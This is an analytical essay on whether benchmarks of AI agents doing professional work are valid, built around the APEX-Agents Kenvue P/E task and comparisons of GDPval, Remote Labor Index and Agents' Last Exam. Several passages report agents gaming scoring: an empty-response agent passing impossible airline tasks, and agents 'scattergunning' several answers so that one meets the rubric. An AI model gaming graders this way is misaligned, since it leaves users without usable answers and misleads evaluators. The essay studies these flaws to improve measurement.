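# What makes a benchmark of AI agents trustworthy: realistic professional tasks, expert authors and expert review

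## How an agent benchmark works and what it would mean to trust one

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Older benchmarks mostly consisted of questions with short answers, such as which digit a picture shows or which of four options is right. An AI agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as files, a browser or a command line, so testers instead give it a piece of work, let it act, and check what it produced. They usually report a single score, the share of tasks the agent completed.

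Many recent benchmarks take their tasks from professions such as banking, law and software engineering, and readers tend to treat a high score as a sign that the agent could do that work for them. That conclusion depends on several assumptions, which are easiest to see by following one task from the request to the score.

### One task from start to score

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 480 tasks that investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote for Mercor, which runs a marketplace for professional experts. One of the shortest tasks begins "Reply back to me with the P/E ratio for KVUE". KVUE is the stock-market symbol of Kenvue, a consumer-health company, and the P/E (price-to-earnings) ratio is the price of one share divided by a year's profit per share. The answer must be given to two decimal places. The price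 has to come from a discounted cash flow model, a spreadsheet that forecasts the cash a company will generate and calculates what that cash is worth today. The profit figure has to be diluted earnings per share, which also counts shares the company may still have to issue, from annual accounts dated December 23, 2025.

A task in an agent benchmark consists of a request, the materials needed to carry it out, and a way to score the result. The materials here are a simulated project, which Vidgen and colleagues call a world. A world holds 166 files on average, along with mail, chat, a calendar, spreadsheets and other applications. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* notes that many of these files and applications are irrelevant to the task. When a task ends in a simple division, most of the work is finding the right two numbers.

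A model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, runs the actions it proposes and manages its memory. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines the agent as the model and the harness together, so a score measures the two together. In APEX-Agents, the harness runs a loop in which the model reads the current state of the work, reasons about what to do next and picks a tool, and the harness runs the tool and returns the result. A successful run on the Kenvue request might list the files, open the valuation spreadsheet, read off the implied share price, search the accounts for diluted earnings, divide one by the other and submit the answer. Any run that goes past 250 steps counts as a failure.

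The harness also supplies standing instructions. Agents in APEX-Agents cannot ask for clarification, and unless a task specifies otherwise they must "use the exact values without rounding them". The rounding instruction can determine whether an agent passes. If a company earns fifty cents a share, rounding the share price by half a cent before dividing changes the price-to-earnings ratio by 0.01, enough to change the second decimal.

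The deliverable is what the agent hands over. For the Kenvue request, it is a one-line message. Of the 480 tasks, 422 call for a message of some kind, and the other 58 require a new or edited document, spreadsheet or presentation. An expert has already produced a reference solution, which serves as the standard in scoring, and a rubric, a list of criteria that are each either true or false of the deliverable. The reference solution for the Kenvue request gives a ratio of 32.38, and the rubric's only criterion is that the output states that ratio. Other rubrics have up to ten criteria, and an agent passes only if it meets every one, because the rubrics include only criteria judged essential.

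Eight agents attempted every task eight times, which produced about 125,000 criteria to grade, far too many for people. Vidgen and colleagues instead used a model judge, an AI model that scores deliverables. For each criterion, the judge receives the request, the agent's output and a log of what the agent changed, and returns "met" or "not met". It does not receive the steps the agent took, so an agent that reached 32.38 through two mistakes that happened to cancel out would get the same mark as one that read the right cells.

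The headline score, Pass@1, is the chance that an agent passes a task in one attempt. Pass@8 is the chance that it passes at least once in eight attempts, and Pass^8 is the chance that it passes all eight times. The best agent in the original paper, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a Pass@1 of 24.0%, a Pass@8 of 36.7% and a Pass^8 of 13.4%. Pass^8 matters most for anyone planning to leave the agent unsupervised.

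Scores have since climbed steeply. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reported 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in September, and the leaderboard on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* page has shown 84.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. These scores are not directly comparable, because Mercor revised the tasks and the judge over this period, and clearer tasks account for part of the rise. Hardly anyone would have given an agent a banker's work because it scored 24%, but some people will at 84%, so what the score means now matters in practice.

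### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, split the reliability of a single task into two conditions. Task validity holds when an agent can solve the task if, and only if, it has the ability that the testers mean to measure. Outcome validity holds when the scoring marks the task as passed if, and only if, the agent in fact completed it. Put together, the conditions make a chain of equivalences:

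ability ⇔ completed task ⇔ passing mark

Each link can break in either direction, by letting a bad agent through or by failing a good one.

Zhu and colleagues cite the airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents, as a failure of task validity. Some of the requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the agent should recognise this and leave the booking alone. An agent that does nothing also leaves the booking alone, so it passes these tasks. Zhu and colleagues built an agent that returned empty responses, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

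In SWE-bench Verified, agents repair faults in real software. Unit tests, which are short programs that check particular behaviours, determine whether a repair counts as successful. Outcome validity fails because the tests miss some cases, so an incorrect repair can pass them.

The Kenvue task could fail in the same ways. If the project folder held two versions of the valuation spreadsheet with different share prices, and nothing showed which was current, a skilled analyst might pick the wrong one and fail despite having the ability being tested. If the judge rejected "32.4, or 32.38 to two decimals" because of the extra figure, it would be marking a completed task as a failure, though a strict manager might agree with the judge.

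Both conditions apply to each task separately. A benchmark could satisfy them on all 480 tasks and still reveal little about banking, if bankers spend their days on other work. The relevant theory for generalizing from the tasks to the profession comes from the testing of people and is older than AI.

### What the theory of testing adds

The closest older practice to an agent benchmark is the work-sample test in hiring. An employer might ask applicants for a translation job to translate a page, or give applicants for an analyst job an hour with a set of accounts. When an applicant does the task well, the employer can assume other things from experience with people, for example that the applicant has not memorised that exact page and would notice if the accounts belonged to the wrong company. Testers cannot rely on that experience with an AI agent, so they have to check these assumptions.

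Test theorists traditionally distinguish three kinds of validity. A benchmark has content validity if its tasks cover the important parts of the field. A banking benchmark, for example, should contain the work that analysts actually do. A benchmark has criterion validity if its scores agree with an outside measure that people care about, such as later performance in the job. It has construct validity if its scores reflect the underlying quality they are supposed to measure. A high score on the banking tasks might reflect financial judgement, or it might mostly reflect skill at searching folders. If it mostly reflects searching, there is less reason to expect the agent to do well for a new client with a tidy folder and a hard problem.

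The name of the ability a benchmark claims to test is a weak guide to what it measures. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" were distinct abilities and the benchmarks measured them well, two reasoning benchmarks should rank models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. One widely used test of social bias ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like other tests of bias. The study left out multi-step tasks, so it does not directly measure the problem for agents, but it gives good reason to distrust a label such as "legal reasoning" until someone has tested it.

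Benchmark papers do not always define what they measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of the articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions concerned something whose meaning is contested. That leaves about 41% of all the benchmarks with a widely agreed definition. Evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure appeared in 53.4% of the articles, counting even an author's suggestion that the design better captured what users want. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

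The review has limits that matter for agents. It covers only conference papers, so it misses benchmarks that companies publish themselves, and it ends before most of the professional benchmarks appeared. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers also reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

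A tester cannot tell from a list of validity types which evidence to collect. Michael Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposed a way to choose. The tester validates an interpretation or use of a score, never the test by itself, by writing out each assumption that leads from the score to the conclusion and then testing the most doubtful ones. In Kane's example, a college uses an algebra test to place students in either calculus or a remedial course. That use assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test measures the required algebra without large errors, and that the cutoff score is in the right place. Less obviously, it also assumes that the remedial course works.

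Suppose the calculus teacher teaches the necessary algebra in class. The test is then a poor guide to placement, though it may still measure algebra well. Kane thought "is this test valid?" was a badly formed question because a test can be valid for one use and not for another. On a rival view, validity belongs to the test itself, because the quality being measured must actually cause the scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) treats the two views as complementary, with the rival view as an account of what validity is and Kane's as an account of how to establish it. Kane's view is more useful for deciding what to conclude from a published score.

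Freiesleben and Zezulka apply his approach to benchmarks, arguing that measurement combined with assumptions yields inference. Even the most modest inference, from the benchmark's tasks to other tasks of the same sort, depends on three conditions. The test data must be independent of the model, they must be independent random draws from one population, and there must be enough of them. The error margin usually reported with a score addresses only the last condition. Vidgen and colleagues, for example, calculated a range of 20.7% to 27.3% for Gemini 3 Flash's score of 24.0% by resampling their own 480 tasks. That range would be just as narrow if the tasks were unlike real banking, or if the model had seen the answers.

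### The argument from a score to a claim about work

The claim is that an agent with a given score can do the kind of real professional work that the reader of the score has in mind. The argument for this claim, written out in Kane's manner, has seven premises.

1. The tasks are real work, of a sort that someone in the profession does for a client or an employer.
2. They are a fair sample of that work, including the parts that are awkward to write down or to score.
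3. Their authors wrote them correctly and reviewers caught the mistakes, so that each request is clear, the materials suffice and the reference solution is right.
4. A pass means acceptable work. A professional who received the deliverable would use it, perhaps after the ordinary amount of checking.
5. The agent earned the pass by doing the task. Mercor has published the APEX-Agents solutions along with the tasks, and although the terms on the dataset's page, Mercor's *APEX–Agents*, forbid training on them, terms of use cannot stop a model from having seen them.
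6. Whoever ran the test did so soundly and reported the result in full, including the harness, the number of attempts and the runs that went badly.
7. The score predicts what its reader wants to know. For a bank that may be hours saved in its own offices, with its own files and its own staff checking the output.

Kane's practical rule for such a list is that an argument is no stronger than its weakest links. More evidence for a premise that nobody doubts adds almost nothing, so a bank gains little from a second survey showing that analysts calculate P/E ratios. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, added that strong support for one part of an argument does not make up for weakness in another. The whole argument may even be weaker than its weakest premise. If each of the seven premises had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all seven held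 would be about 48%. Real premises hold by degrees and are seldom independent, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows how a benchmark that looks respectable at every point can still be weak evidence.

In APEX-Agents, one false premise was enough to make a score misleading. In July 2026 the benchmark's maintainers noticed agents giving several answers to questions that had only one. Suppose an agent answers the Kenvue request with 32.38 but also gives a second ratio based on the market price, leaving the banker to choose. The agent passes because the criterion requires only that the output state 32.38. The request may be real banking work, the reference solution and the agent's arithmetic correct, and the report complete, but the banker still has no answer, because choosing the right price was most of the task. Bennett and colleagues call this habit scattergunning. After they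 introduced a judge that gives such answers zero, some older models scored more than 20% lower on Pass@1 than under the earlier style of grading, even though their instructions included a warning about it.

The old scores still supported a narrower claim, that the correct figure was somewhere in what the agent wrote. A bank whose analysts check every figure might find that useful. When a premise fails, a narrower conclusion often still holds, but it causes problems if people keep repeating the wider one.

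Premises can also each be true and still not connect. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes a common line of reasoning that goes from a model's benchmark score to a product built on that model, then to the product's output after human review, and finally to the consequences for clients. Those are four different things, and a sound study of one may provide no evidence about the next. A benchmark and a law firm's trial can both cover "legal tasks" but have no task, system or measure of success in common. In Reynolds's example from practice, companies advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations (invented or false statements) because the tools drew their answers from retrieved documents. A later evaluation, with its methods registered in advance, found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

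## What makes a task real professional work

Nearly all benchmark makers describe their tasks as realistic, but they use the word for three different properties. Sometimes the task comes from work somebody actually did, such as a floor plan a homeowner paid an architect to draw. Sometimes an author made it up to resemble work, for example by inventing a company and writing the contracts it might have signed. And sometimes the task is simply hard, which readers tend to take as a sign that it is professional work.

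A task's difficulty is poor evidence that it is realistic. Reciting a tax code's section numbers from memory is hard, but no client pays for it, while the Kenvue request is ordinary and fairly easy. Professionals also do not rate most of their work as especially hard. For *GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate 1,320 tasks from their own occupations on a scale of one to five. The tasks averaged 4.43 for representativeness and 3.20 for difficulty.

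Authors who adjust tasks to make current models fail may make those tasks less like ordinary work. The professionals who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks could run their drafts on leading models and revise them based on the results. Epoch AI found it unclear how much this had made the tasks unrepresentative of ordinary work.

### Seven dimensions of realism

A task can closely resemble real work in one respect and differ greatly from it in another, so it helps to consider each respect separately.

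- Origin: did somebody do this work for a client or employer, or did an author write it for the benchmark?
- Materials: does the agent receive only the files it needs, or must it find them among others, some of them outdated or contradictory?
- Tools: can the agent use the software that professionals use?
- Specification: how much does the request spell out about what the client wants and how to produce it?
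- Contact: can the agent ask questions, and do clients or colleagues respond, send new information or change their minds?
- Length: how long would a professional take?
- Acceptance: what must the deliverable achieve to count as done?

GDPval, APEX-Agents, Agents' Last Exam and Remote Labor Index combine these very differently. The University of California, Berkeley, led the work on Agents' Last Exam (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI jointly built Remote Labor Index, which contains 240 freelance projects (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025).

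| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Agents' Last Exam | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Experts' own work products, adapted | Invented projects that professionals role-played | Experts' past projects, rebuilt for automatic scoring | Mostly completed freelance projects |
| Materials | Only what the task needs | 166 files on average, many irrelevant | Input files and installed software | Brief and necessary input files |
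| Tools | Web search and code, for OpenAI's models | Simulated office applications, no web search | A virtual machine with professional software | In 2026, a desktop with over 30 professional applications |
| Specification | Full | Full | Full, down to file names | A brief that reviewers checked for gaps |
| Contact | None | None | None | None |
| Length | 7 hours on average | 1.8 hours on average (estimate) | Hours to weeks | 28.9 hours on average |
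| Acceptance | An expert prefers it to a professional's version, or calls a tie | It meets every criterion in the rubric | It passes scripted checks, mostly against a reference | It matches a professional's version and a reasonable client would accept it |

### Where the tasks come from

The Remote Labor Index has the most direct claim to using real work. Mazeika and colleagues posted jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork and bought samples of finished work for an average of $41 each. These samples supplied 207 of the 240 projects. Each project consists of a brief, the input files, the professional's deliverable, and the hours and price the professional reported. According to Epoch AI's summary of the public projects, one freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features.

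Even here, some information about the original job is lost. The freelancers supplied the briefs after the jobs were over, and reviewers followed up to fill gaps, but anything the client and freelancer had settled in conversation during the job is missing unless someone added it to the brief.

GDPval is a step further from the original job. An expert starts each task with something they produced at work, writes a request around it and attaches any reference files. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker uses a price list to prepare a quote for a prospective client, following World Health Organization standards. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that depends heavily on tacit knowledge, personal information, proprietary software or communication between people. Epoch AI describes the tasks as devised by experts, which is fair because each expert builds a self-contained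 exercise around real work. Real tasks also become outdated, and Epoch AI found that about 5% of GDPval's public tasks assume a date that has now passed. An agent with web access may therefore be able to look up what the professional had to forecast.

Teams of professionals carried out the projects in APEX-Agents over five to ten days, without a real client. They took roles such as partner and associate, with one expert playing the customer, and they exchanged emails, did research and produced deliverables. In one scenario, consultants at the invented firm NorthPoint Strategy Partners plan a wellness company's expansion abroad. Of the 33 resulting worlds, 22 contain only fictional entities, nine place real companies in fictional scenarios, and two mix real and fictional companies. The folders hold duplicate files and half-finished work on other projects. Epoch AI thought this clutter probably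 helped realism, though it could not say how true to life it was.

The next step in this design is weaker, because Vidgen and colleagues had experts write the tasks after each world was complete. The questions an agent answers about the files may therefore not have come up while the team was doing the project.

For Agents' Last Exam, practitioners submit past projects that took them days or weeks, and engineers turn each one into a runnable task. Sun and colleagues write that every task comes from a completed project, but they commissioned 530 of the 1,490, and it is less clear whether those ever had a client. They accept a task only if it is representative, complex and verifiable. A representative task must match professional practice, including the software used. In their example, an architect turning a flat blueprint into a 3D model would work in SolidWorks or Rhino rather than AutoCAD.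 A complex task must be a whole piece of work. They reject applying a colour filter in the video editor DaVinci, but accept moving a running cheetah into footage of another race, because that requires tracking the animal, cutting it out, placing it in the new scene and matching the colours.

A graphical program is the main tool for 34% of the public tasks, but agents did much of that work through the command line instead. A client who wants only the finished file would not mind, but a colleague who has to edit it in the usual program might.

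### How much the request spells out

Employees often have to work out what their boss wants, but GDPval requests contain the full context. Expert graders rated 89% of the requests well-specified, meaning about as clear and detailed as they would expect in practice. Patwardhan and colleagues still list precise specification as a limitation, because finding the context is often part of the job.

To test how much the detail in task requests matters, researchers shortened the requests to 42% of their original length on average. The short versions left out where to find particular data in the files, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse on these versions and struggled in particular to work out the context.

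This supports the suspicion that full requests overstate agents' ability, but it does not show by how much relative to people. The professional who produced the deliverable presumably knew the whole context, so only the model had to work with less. A new employee given the short request might have done worse too, although the employee could have asked a question. Some of the drop may also come from the missing formatting instructions, and getting the format wrong is less serious than misunderstanding the job.

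### Contact with other people

Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 finance professionals, consultants and lawyers, who reported spending about 28% of their working time on communication and meetings. But in all four benchmarks, an agent receives one request, works alone and hands in one set of outputs.

In *DeliverBench*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to restore some of what this leaves out by rebuilding 11 projects from real materials so that later steps depend on earlier ones. New documents arrive along the way, simulated clients comment on what the agent has sent them, and the agent has to keep working with its own earlier files, including any mistakes in them. In a refinancing project, the findings about a company shape the loan terms, which then go into a financial model.

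The best of seven systems, built on Claude Opus 5, scored 65.0 out of 100 on the final packages. Every system scored 11.3 to 18.5 points lower on the final packages than on the individual steps. The drop doesn't measure only lost coherence, because the final packages are graded on extra criteria, including consistency between files. In one package, the closing memo and the task register contradicted each other about what was holding the project up. Separate one-shot tasks would not have exposed that kind of contradiction.

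### What counts as acceptable

Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index compare an agent's deliverable with the professional's and give it one of three grades. The lowest grade is for work that falls short of the professional's version and that a reasonable client would not accept as the commissioned work. The middle grade is for work that satisfies the brief as well as the professional's version and that such a client would accept. The top grade is for acceptable work that is better overall than the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that receive one of the top two grades. Mazeika and colleagues first tried a separate rubric for each project, but found that a deliverable could satisfy its rubric and still fall below professional standards, especially in design.

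The grades have no obvious place for work that is slightly worse than the professional's but good enough to pay for, though real clients often accept such work. In GDPval, too, a deliverable can lose to a professional's and still be usable. When other experts re-examined deliverables that had lost, they most often judged GPT-5's to be acceptable but subpar.

When the Remote Labor Index launched in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. An earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation, according to the Chinese news report *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026).

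More time and better tools explain part of the rise. Epoch AI notes that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, a desktop with professional applications and a second agent to criticise their drafts. Most of the work still fell short. Fable 5's redesign of an engagement ring looked good at first, but the prongs holding the stone were crude, and the Center for AI Safety judged that it would not pass as finished work.

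Longer projects were no harder for these agents than shorter ones. The agents still cannot transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours. In GDPval, however, models did best on tasks of under two hours and worse as the tasks got longer. Length therefore indicates how much work is at stake, but is a less reliable guide to difficulty. Average lengths can also mislead. Patwardhan and colleagues give an average of seven hours for GDPval, but their table for the full set shows a mean of 8.6 hours and a median of four, because a few tasks take weeks.

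### Why realism and easy scoring pull against each other

Most commissions leave the worker some freedom. Ten designers with the same brief will produce ten different logos, and the client might be happy to pay for several of them. Scoring a deliverable with little effort requires something fixed to compare it with, such as a number or a file with known contents. A benchmark author can choose only work that has one right answer, which narrows the benchmark, or remove the freedom from other work, which changes the job.

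A team that sets open-ended tasks has to pay people to judge the results. In GDPval, each comparison took an expert more than an hour. The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its evaluators with an agent that opens both the AI's and the human's deliverables and judges them as a client would. Even after calibration on older models, the agent reported much higher automation rates than people did, with 17.9% against 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% against 8.3% for Opus 4.8, though it ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did.

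According to the Center, inspecting such work takes the same skill with professional software that agents lack when doing it. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude, untextured 3D model. Only someone who opened the 3D model would notice that the picture was not a rendering of it.

Using human evaluators does not remove the conflict either. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end programming because evaluators could not easily assess it on a web platform, and search-engine optimisation because its results take time to appear. They also excluded any project that required interaction with people.

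Sun and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks lacked realism, breadth or verifiability, and that Agents' Last Exam has all three. Scripts do most of the scoring. If the only proposed way to score a task is to ask a model whether the result looks right, reviewers send the task back for engineers to make it checkable. How much realism a task loses in being made checkable depends on the job.

One of their tasks leaves out very little of the real work. The agent examines nine chest X-rays and decides which of two readers marked an area of collapsed lung more accurately. Settling disagreements between readers is a normal part of preparing medical data, and the choice is easy to check. An injection-moulding task leaves out more. The agent opens a prepared project in the simulation program Moldex3D, applies a file of process settings, runs the analysis and reports pressures, forces and times,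 which must fall within 1% of the reference values. Engineers do run such simulations, and the results are already numbers that can be checked. But the task omits choosing good settings, which is largely what a manufacturer pays an engineer to do.

The change is greater with creative work. Sun and colleagues reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it gives a scorer no objective target. They prefer a task that asks the agent to reproduce an existing game in the program RPGMaker XP, so that a script can compare the maps, characters and events. This tests skill with the program but not design, which is what a games studio would hire a designer for.

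Scoring can also add requirements that no client has. In a task on transcribing orchestral music, the agent must deliver a printable score, a MIDI file and a screenshot of the notation software. An agent that omits the screenshot scores zero, no matter how good its transcription is.

Agents' Last Exam combines realistic tasks with automatic scoring in fields where professionals work towards a definite answer. In other fields, it alters the assignment so that it can be scored automatically. The best system in the published results, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, fully passed 24.0% of the tasks, and strict file requirements probably account for some of the failures.

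### When the client leaves out what matters

Clients often cannot say what they need because they do not know which facts are important. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) is a family of benchmarks built around this problem. The October release covers tax, with 50 assignments and 1,789 files. Tax experts based the assignments on situations in professional practice, so the assignments come less directly from real work than those in the Remote Labor Index, but the requests are closer to what a client might send.

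In one assignment, Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024, asks whether selling in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for tax. Sellers can exclude up to $250,000 of gains if they have lived in the property for two of the previous five years, and both dates qualify. She would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, but she does not ask about a deadline. OpenAI's Astra failed to mention it in any of its five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus pointed it out every time.

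In another assignment, a company that services silos believes it operates only in Alabama. A dispatch log in its files shows crews working in five states, so it may owe taxes in the others. An attempt passes if it meets at least 95% of the criteria, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time.

Leaving things out creates a scoring problem, because the author has to decide which unmentioned matters a competent professional would raise, and the agent cannot see that list. The silo company is an easy case, because the evidence is in the files and advice that ignored it could be badly wrong. Anna's case is more arguable, because both of her dates fall at least seven months before the deadline, so an adviser who compared only those dates would give her a correct answer. Surge AI argues that the sale could slip and that a good adviser warns clients about risks they do not know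 of. Most advisers would probably mention the deadline, but they might well disagree about whether an answer that omits it should fail. The more a benchmark relies on unmentioned matters, the more it needs several professionals to agree beforehand on what belongs in the answer.

### Is a one-number lookup professional work?

The Kenvue request goes to the other extreme and leaves almost nothing out. Of the 480 tasks in APEX-Agents, 92 have a single criterion.

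There is a good case for including such tasks. Senior bankers do send analysts messages like this, and a wrong ratio in a client presentation is embarrassing. Finding the right figure in a crowded folder takes some care. Vidgen and colleagues also point out that a single value can depend on a long calculation. To report a company's revised EBITDA, a common measure of operating profit, an agent may have to follow many constraints and update a series of intermediate figures. Vidgen and colleagues chose the Kenvue request as an example because it is short, so it is not typical of the benchmark.

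However, the Kenvue task is only a division, which nobody would hire a banker to do. The request already specifies the choices that call for a banker's judgement, such as whether to use the market price or the one from the valuation model. Two of the other benchmarks might well have excluded the task. GDPval's automatic screening flags tasks that look like five minutes' work, and Sun and colleagues exclude anything that amounts to a few operations. An analyst would also normally show where the numbers came from so that the boss could check them, which the Kenvue criterion does not require.

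Whether a task that ends in a single number is professional work depends on what it takes to produce the number. An agent that has to rebuild a financial model to get a revised EBITDA has done professional work, even if its reply is short. The Kenvue ratio is a step within professional work, and a pass shows that the agent can find and combine figures that someone else has specified. A bank could use that ability, but it would learn little about whether the agent could decide which ratio a client needed. Both kinds of task can have a single criterion, so a reader can't distinguish them from the rubric alone. The experts' estimates of how long each task takes are a better guide, and for the banking tasks they average 1.36 hours.

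## Whether the tasks are a fair sample of the work

A benchmark made up entirely of real work can still misrepresent the job, either by leaving out part of it or by including every part in the wrong proportions. If all 160 banking tasks in APEX-Agents were like the Kenvue request, for example, an agent could pass them all and still be unable to build the valuation model behind the ratios.

It is hard for a benchmark to cover everything a job involves. The professionals whom Vidgen and colleagues surveyed spent only 47% of their time on the core activities of their jobs. The rest went on learning, administration, communication, meetings and unproductive time. The survey team sorted the core activities into 18 categories to guide task writing, so even a perfect sample of those activities would cover a little under half of the working week.

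Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) point out in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* that a benchmark may sample a small part of an occupation and still carry the name of the whole profession. To see what is missing, a tester needs an independent list of what people in the occupation do.

### O*NET and the coverage of 43 benchmarks

The usual list of occupations and their tasks is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, which the US Department of Labor maintains. It has 1,016 occupation entries in 23 job families, such as management or legal occupations. Most entries list the occupation's tasks, such as "prepare adjusting journal entries" for accountants, often with ratings of how frequent and how important each task is. O*NET also describes 41 work activities that recur across occupations, such as getting information.

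*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (March 2026), by Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, uses O*NET to examine the field of agent benchmarks as a whole. It covers 43 benchmarks, with 72,342 tasks in total. In each benchmark, agents act in an interactive environment and at least some of the tasks correspond to real work. The team built two trees from O*NET. The domain tree branches from job families to occupations to tasks, and the skill tree branches from four broad categories down to the 41 activities. A path runs from the root of a tree to one of its end points, for example from business and finance to accountants to adjusting journal entries.

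OpenAI's GPT-5 read the tasks and listed every path that each one touched. To save money, the team sampled the larger benchmarks in batches of five tasks until new batches added almost nothing, which left 10,288 tasks to map. They defined coverage as

coverage = (distinct paths that the tasks touch) ÷ (all paths in the tree)

Coverage counts each path once, no matter how many tasks touch it, so it measures breadth but not proportions. To check proportions, the team counted the examples in each job family and compared the counts with US employment.

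Two people checked the mapping by hand on 90 random examples, and agreement was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. The paper's appendix instead reports three graduate students, 20 examples from each benchmark, and agreement of 92% and 93%. Both versions imply an error rate of roughly one in ten. Many disagreements involved tasks with little context, such as "build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or computing. Errors at that rate matter little for a family with a large share of the examples, but they make shares of one or two per cent imprecise.

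The computing and mathematics family, mostly programming, dominates the examples, yet it accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Wang and colleagues estimate that 88% of management work is digital, but management gets 1.4% of the examples. Legal work is 70% digital and gets 0.3%, and architecture and engineering are 71% digital and get 0.7%. The benchmarks also concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, and include little interaction with other people.

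Wang and colleagues think this is because researchers favour fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check. That fits the conflict between realism and scoring described earlier. The exact shares depend on which 43 benchmarks the team chose and could change quickly. For example, only about 60 of the 19,179 mapped examples (0.3%) are legal work, while APEX-Agents, which the study did not include, has 160 law tasks.

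Individual benchmarks differ widely in coverage. GDPval's 220 public tasks cover 47.8% of the domain tree, while the 2,294 tasks of SWE-bench, the larger set of software repairs from which SWE-bench Verified comes, cover 13.0%. These figures are coarser than the formula suggests, because one task in one occupation is enough to cover a whole job family. The figures evidently count families, 11 of 23 for GDPval and 3 of 23 for SWE-bench, since every domain percentage in the study's table is a multiple of 1/23.

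The same 220 GDPval tasks reach nearly half of the job families, but Patwardhan and colleagues found that they touch only 208 of 1,470 individual O*NET tasks, or 14.15%. GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, also covers 47.8% of the families, and few people would treat it as a test of professional work. A bank or a hospital should therefore care more about the share of individual tasks covered, calculated for its own occupations.

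### Choosing by wages

Coverage describes a finished benchmark, but benchmark authors need a rule for choosing occupations before they start, and that rule determines what an overall score means. Patwardhan and colleagues chose the occupations in GDPval by starting with the economy as a whole and narrowing from there.

1. They took the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, from real estate (13.8%) to information (5.4%).
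2. They assigned each occupation to the sector that employs the most people in it.
3. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each of an occupation's O*NET tasks as digital or not. The team weighted the tasks by frequency, importance and relevance, and kept the occupation if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total.
4. Within each sector they aimed for the five remaining occupations with the largest total wages.

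Total wages depend on the number of workers as well as on their pay, so customer service representatives, at $123.70 billion a year, rank above personal financial advisers, at $43.33 billion. The procedure produced a list of 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion.

Choosing five occupations per sector spreads the benchmark across the economy, but it also gives small occupations a large share of the tasks relative to their wages. Concierges, whose wages total $1.80 billion, are included because they rank fifth in real estate. An occupation that ranked sixth in a richer sector would be excluded, even if its total wages were far higher. General and operations managers earn $477.16 billion, about 16% of the wages of all 44 occupations, but they have 30 tasks, or 2.3% of the full set, the same number as concierges. Equal numbers of tasks make occupations easier to compare,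 but they also make the overall score an average over occupations, which can differ a lot from an average weighted by wages.

Registered nurses pass the 60% rule, but GDPval contains only work that people can do on a computer. A good score on the nursing tasks is therefore evidence about nurses' paperwork but not about bedside care.

### Choosing by kind of work

Sun and colleagues wanted Agents' Last Exam to include every kind of professional computer work whose results a tester can check, and they did not rank occupations by economic value. They used a small OpenAI model to screen the 1,016 O*NET entries against that description, based on each entry's tasks, activities and typical software. After merging variants of the same occupation, they had 117 occupation codes. They grouped these by field, method and work product into 51 subfields, and an occupation could belong to several. They then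 added four subfields for newer work that the official classification does not yet recognise, for a total of 55.

Agents' Last Exam has at least one task in each of its 55 subfields. Sun and colleagues sorted 16 earlier benchmarks into the same subfields and found that those benchmarks together missed 13. This is useful for finding neglected work, such as parts of engineering or science that pay little in total. But the comparison favours Agents' Last Exam, because the same team chose the subfields and then collected tasks to fill them. The subfields also leave out work without a checkable result, so a benchmark could cover all 55 and still miss some of what professionals do at a computer.

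### Choosing what workers want to hand over

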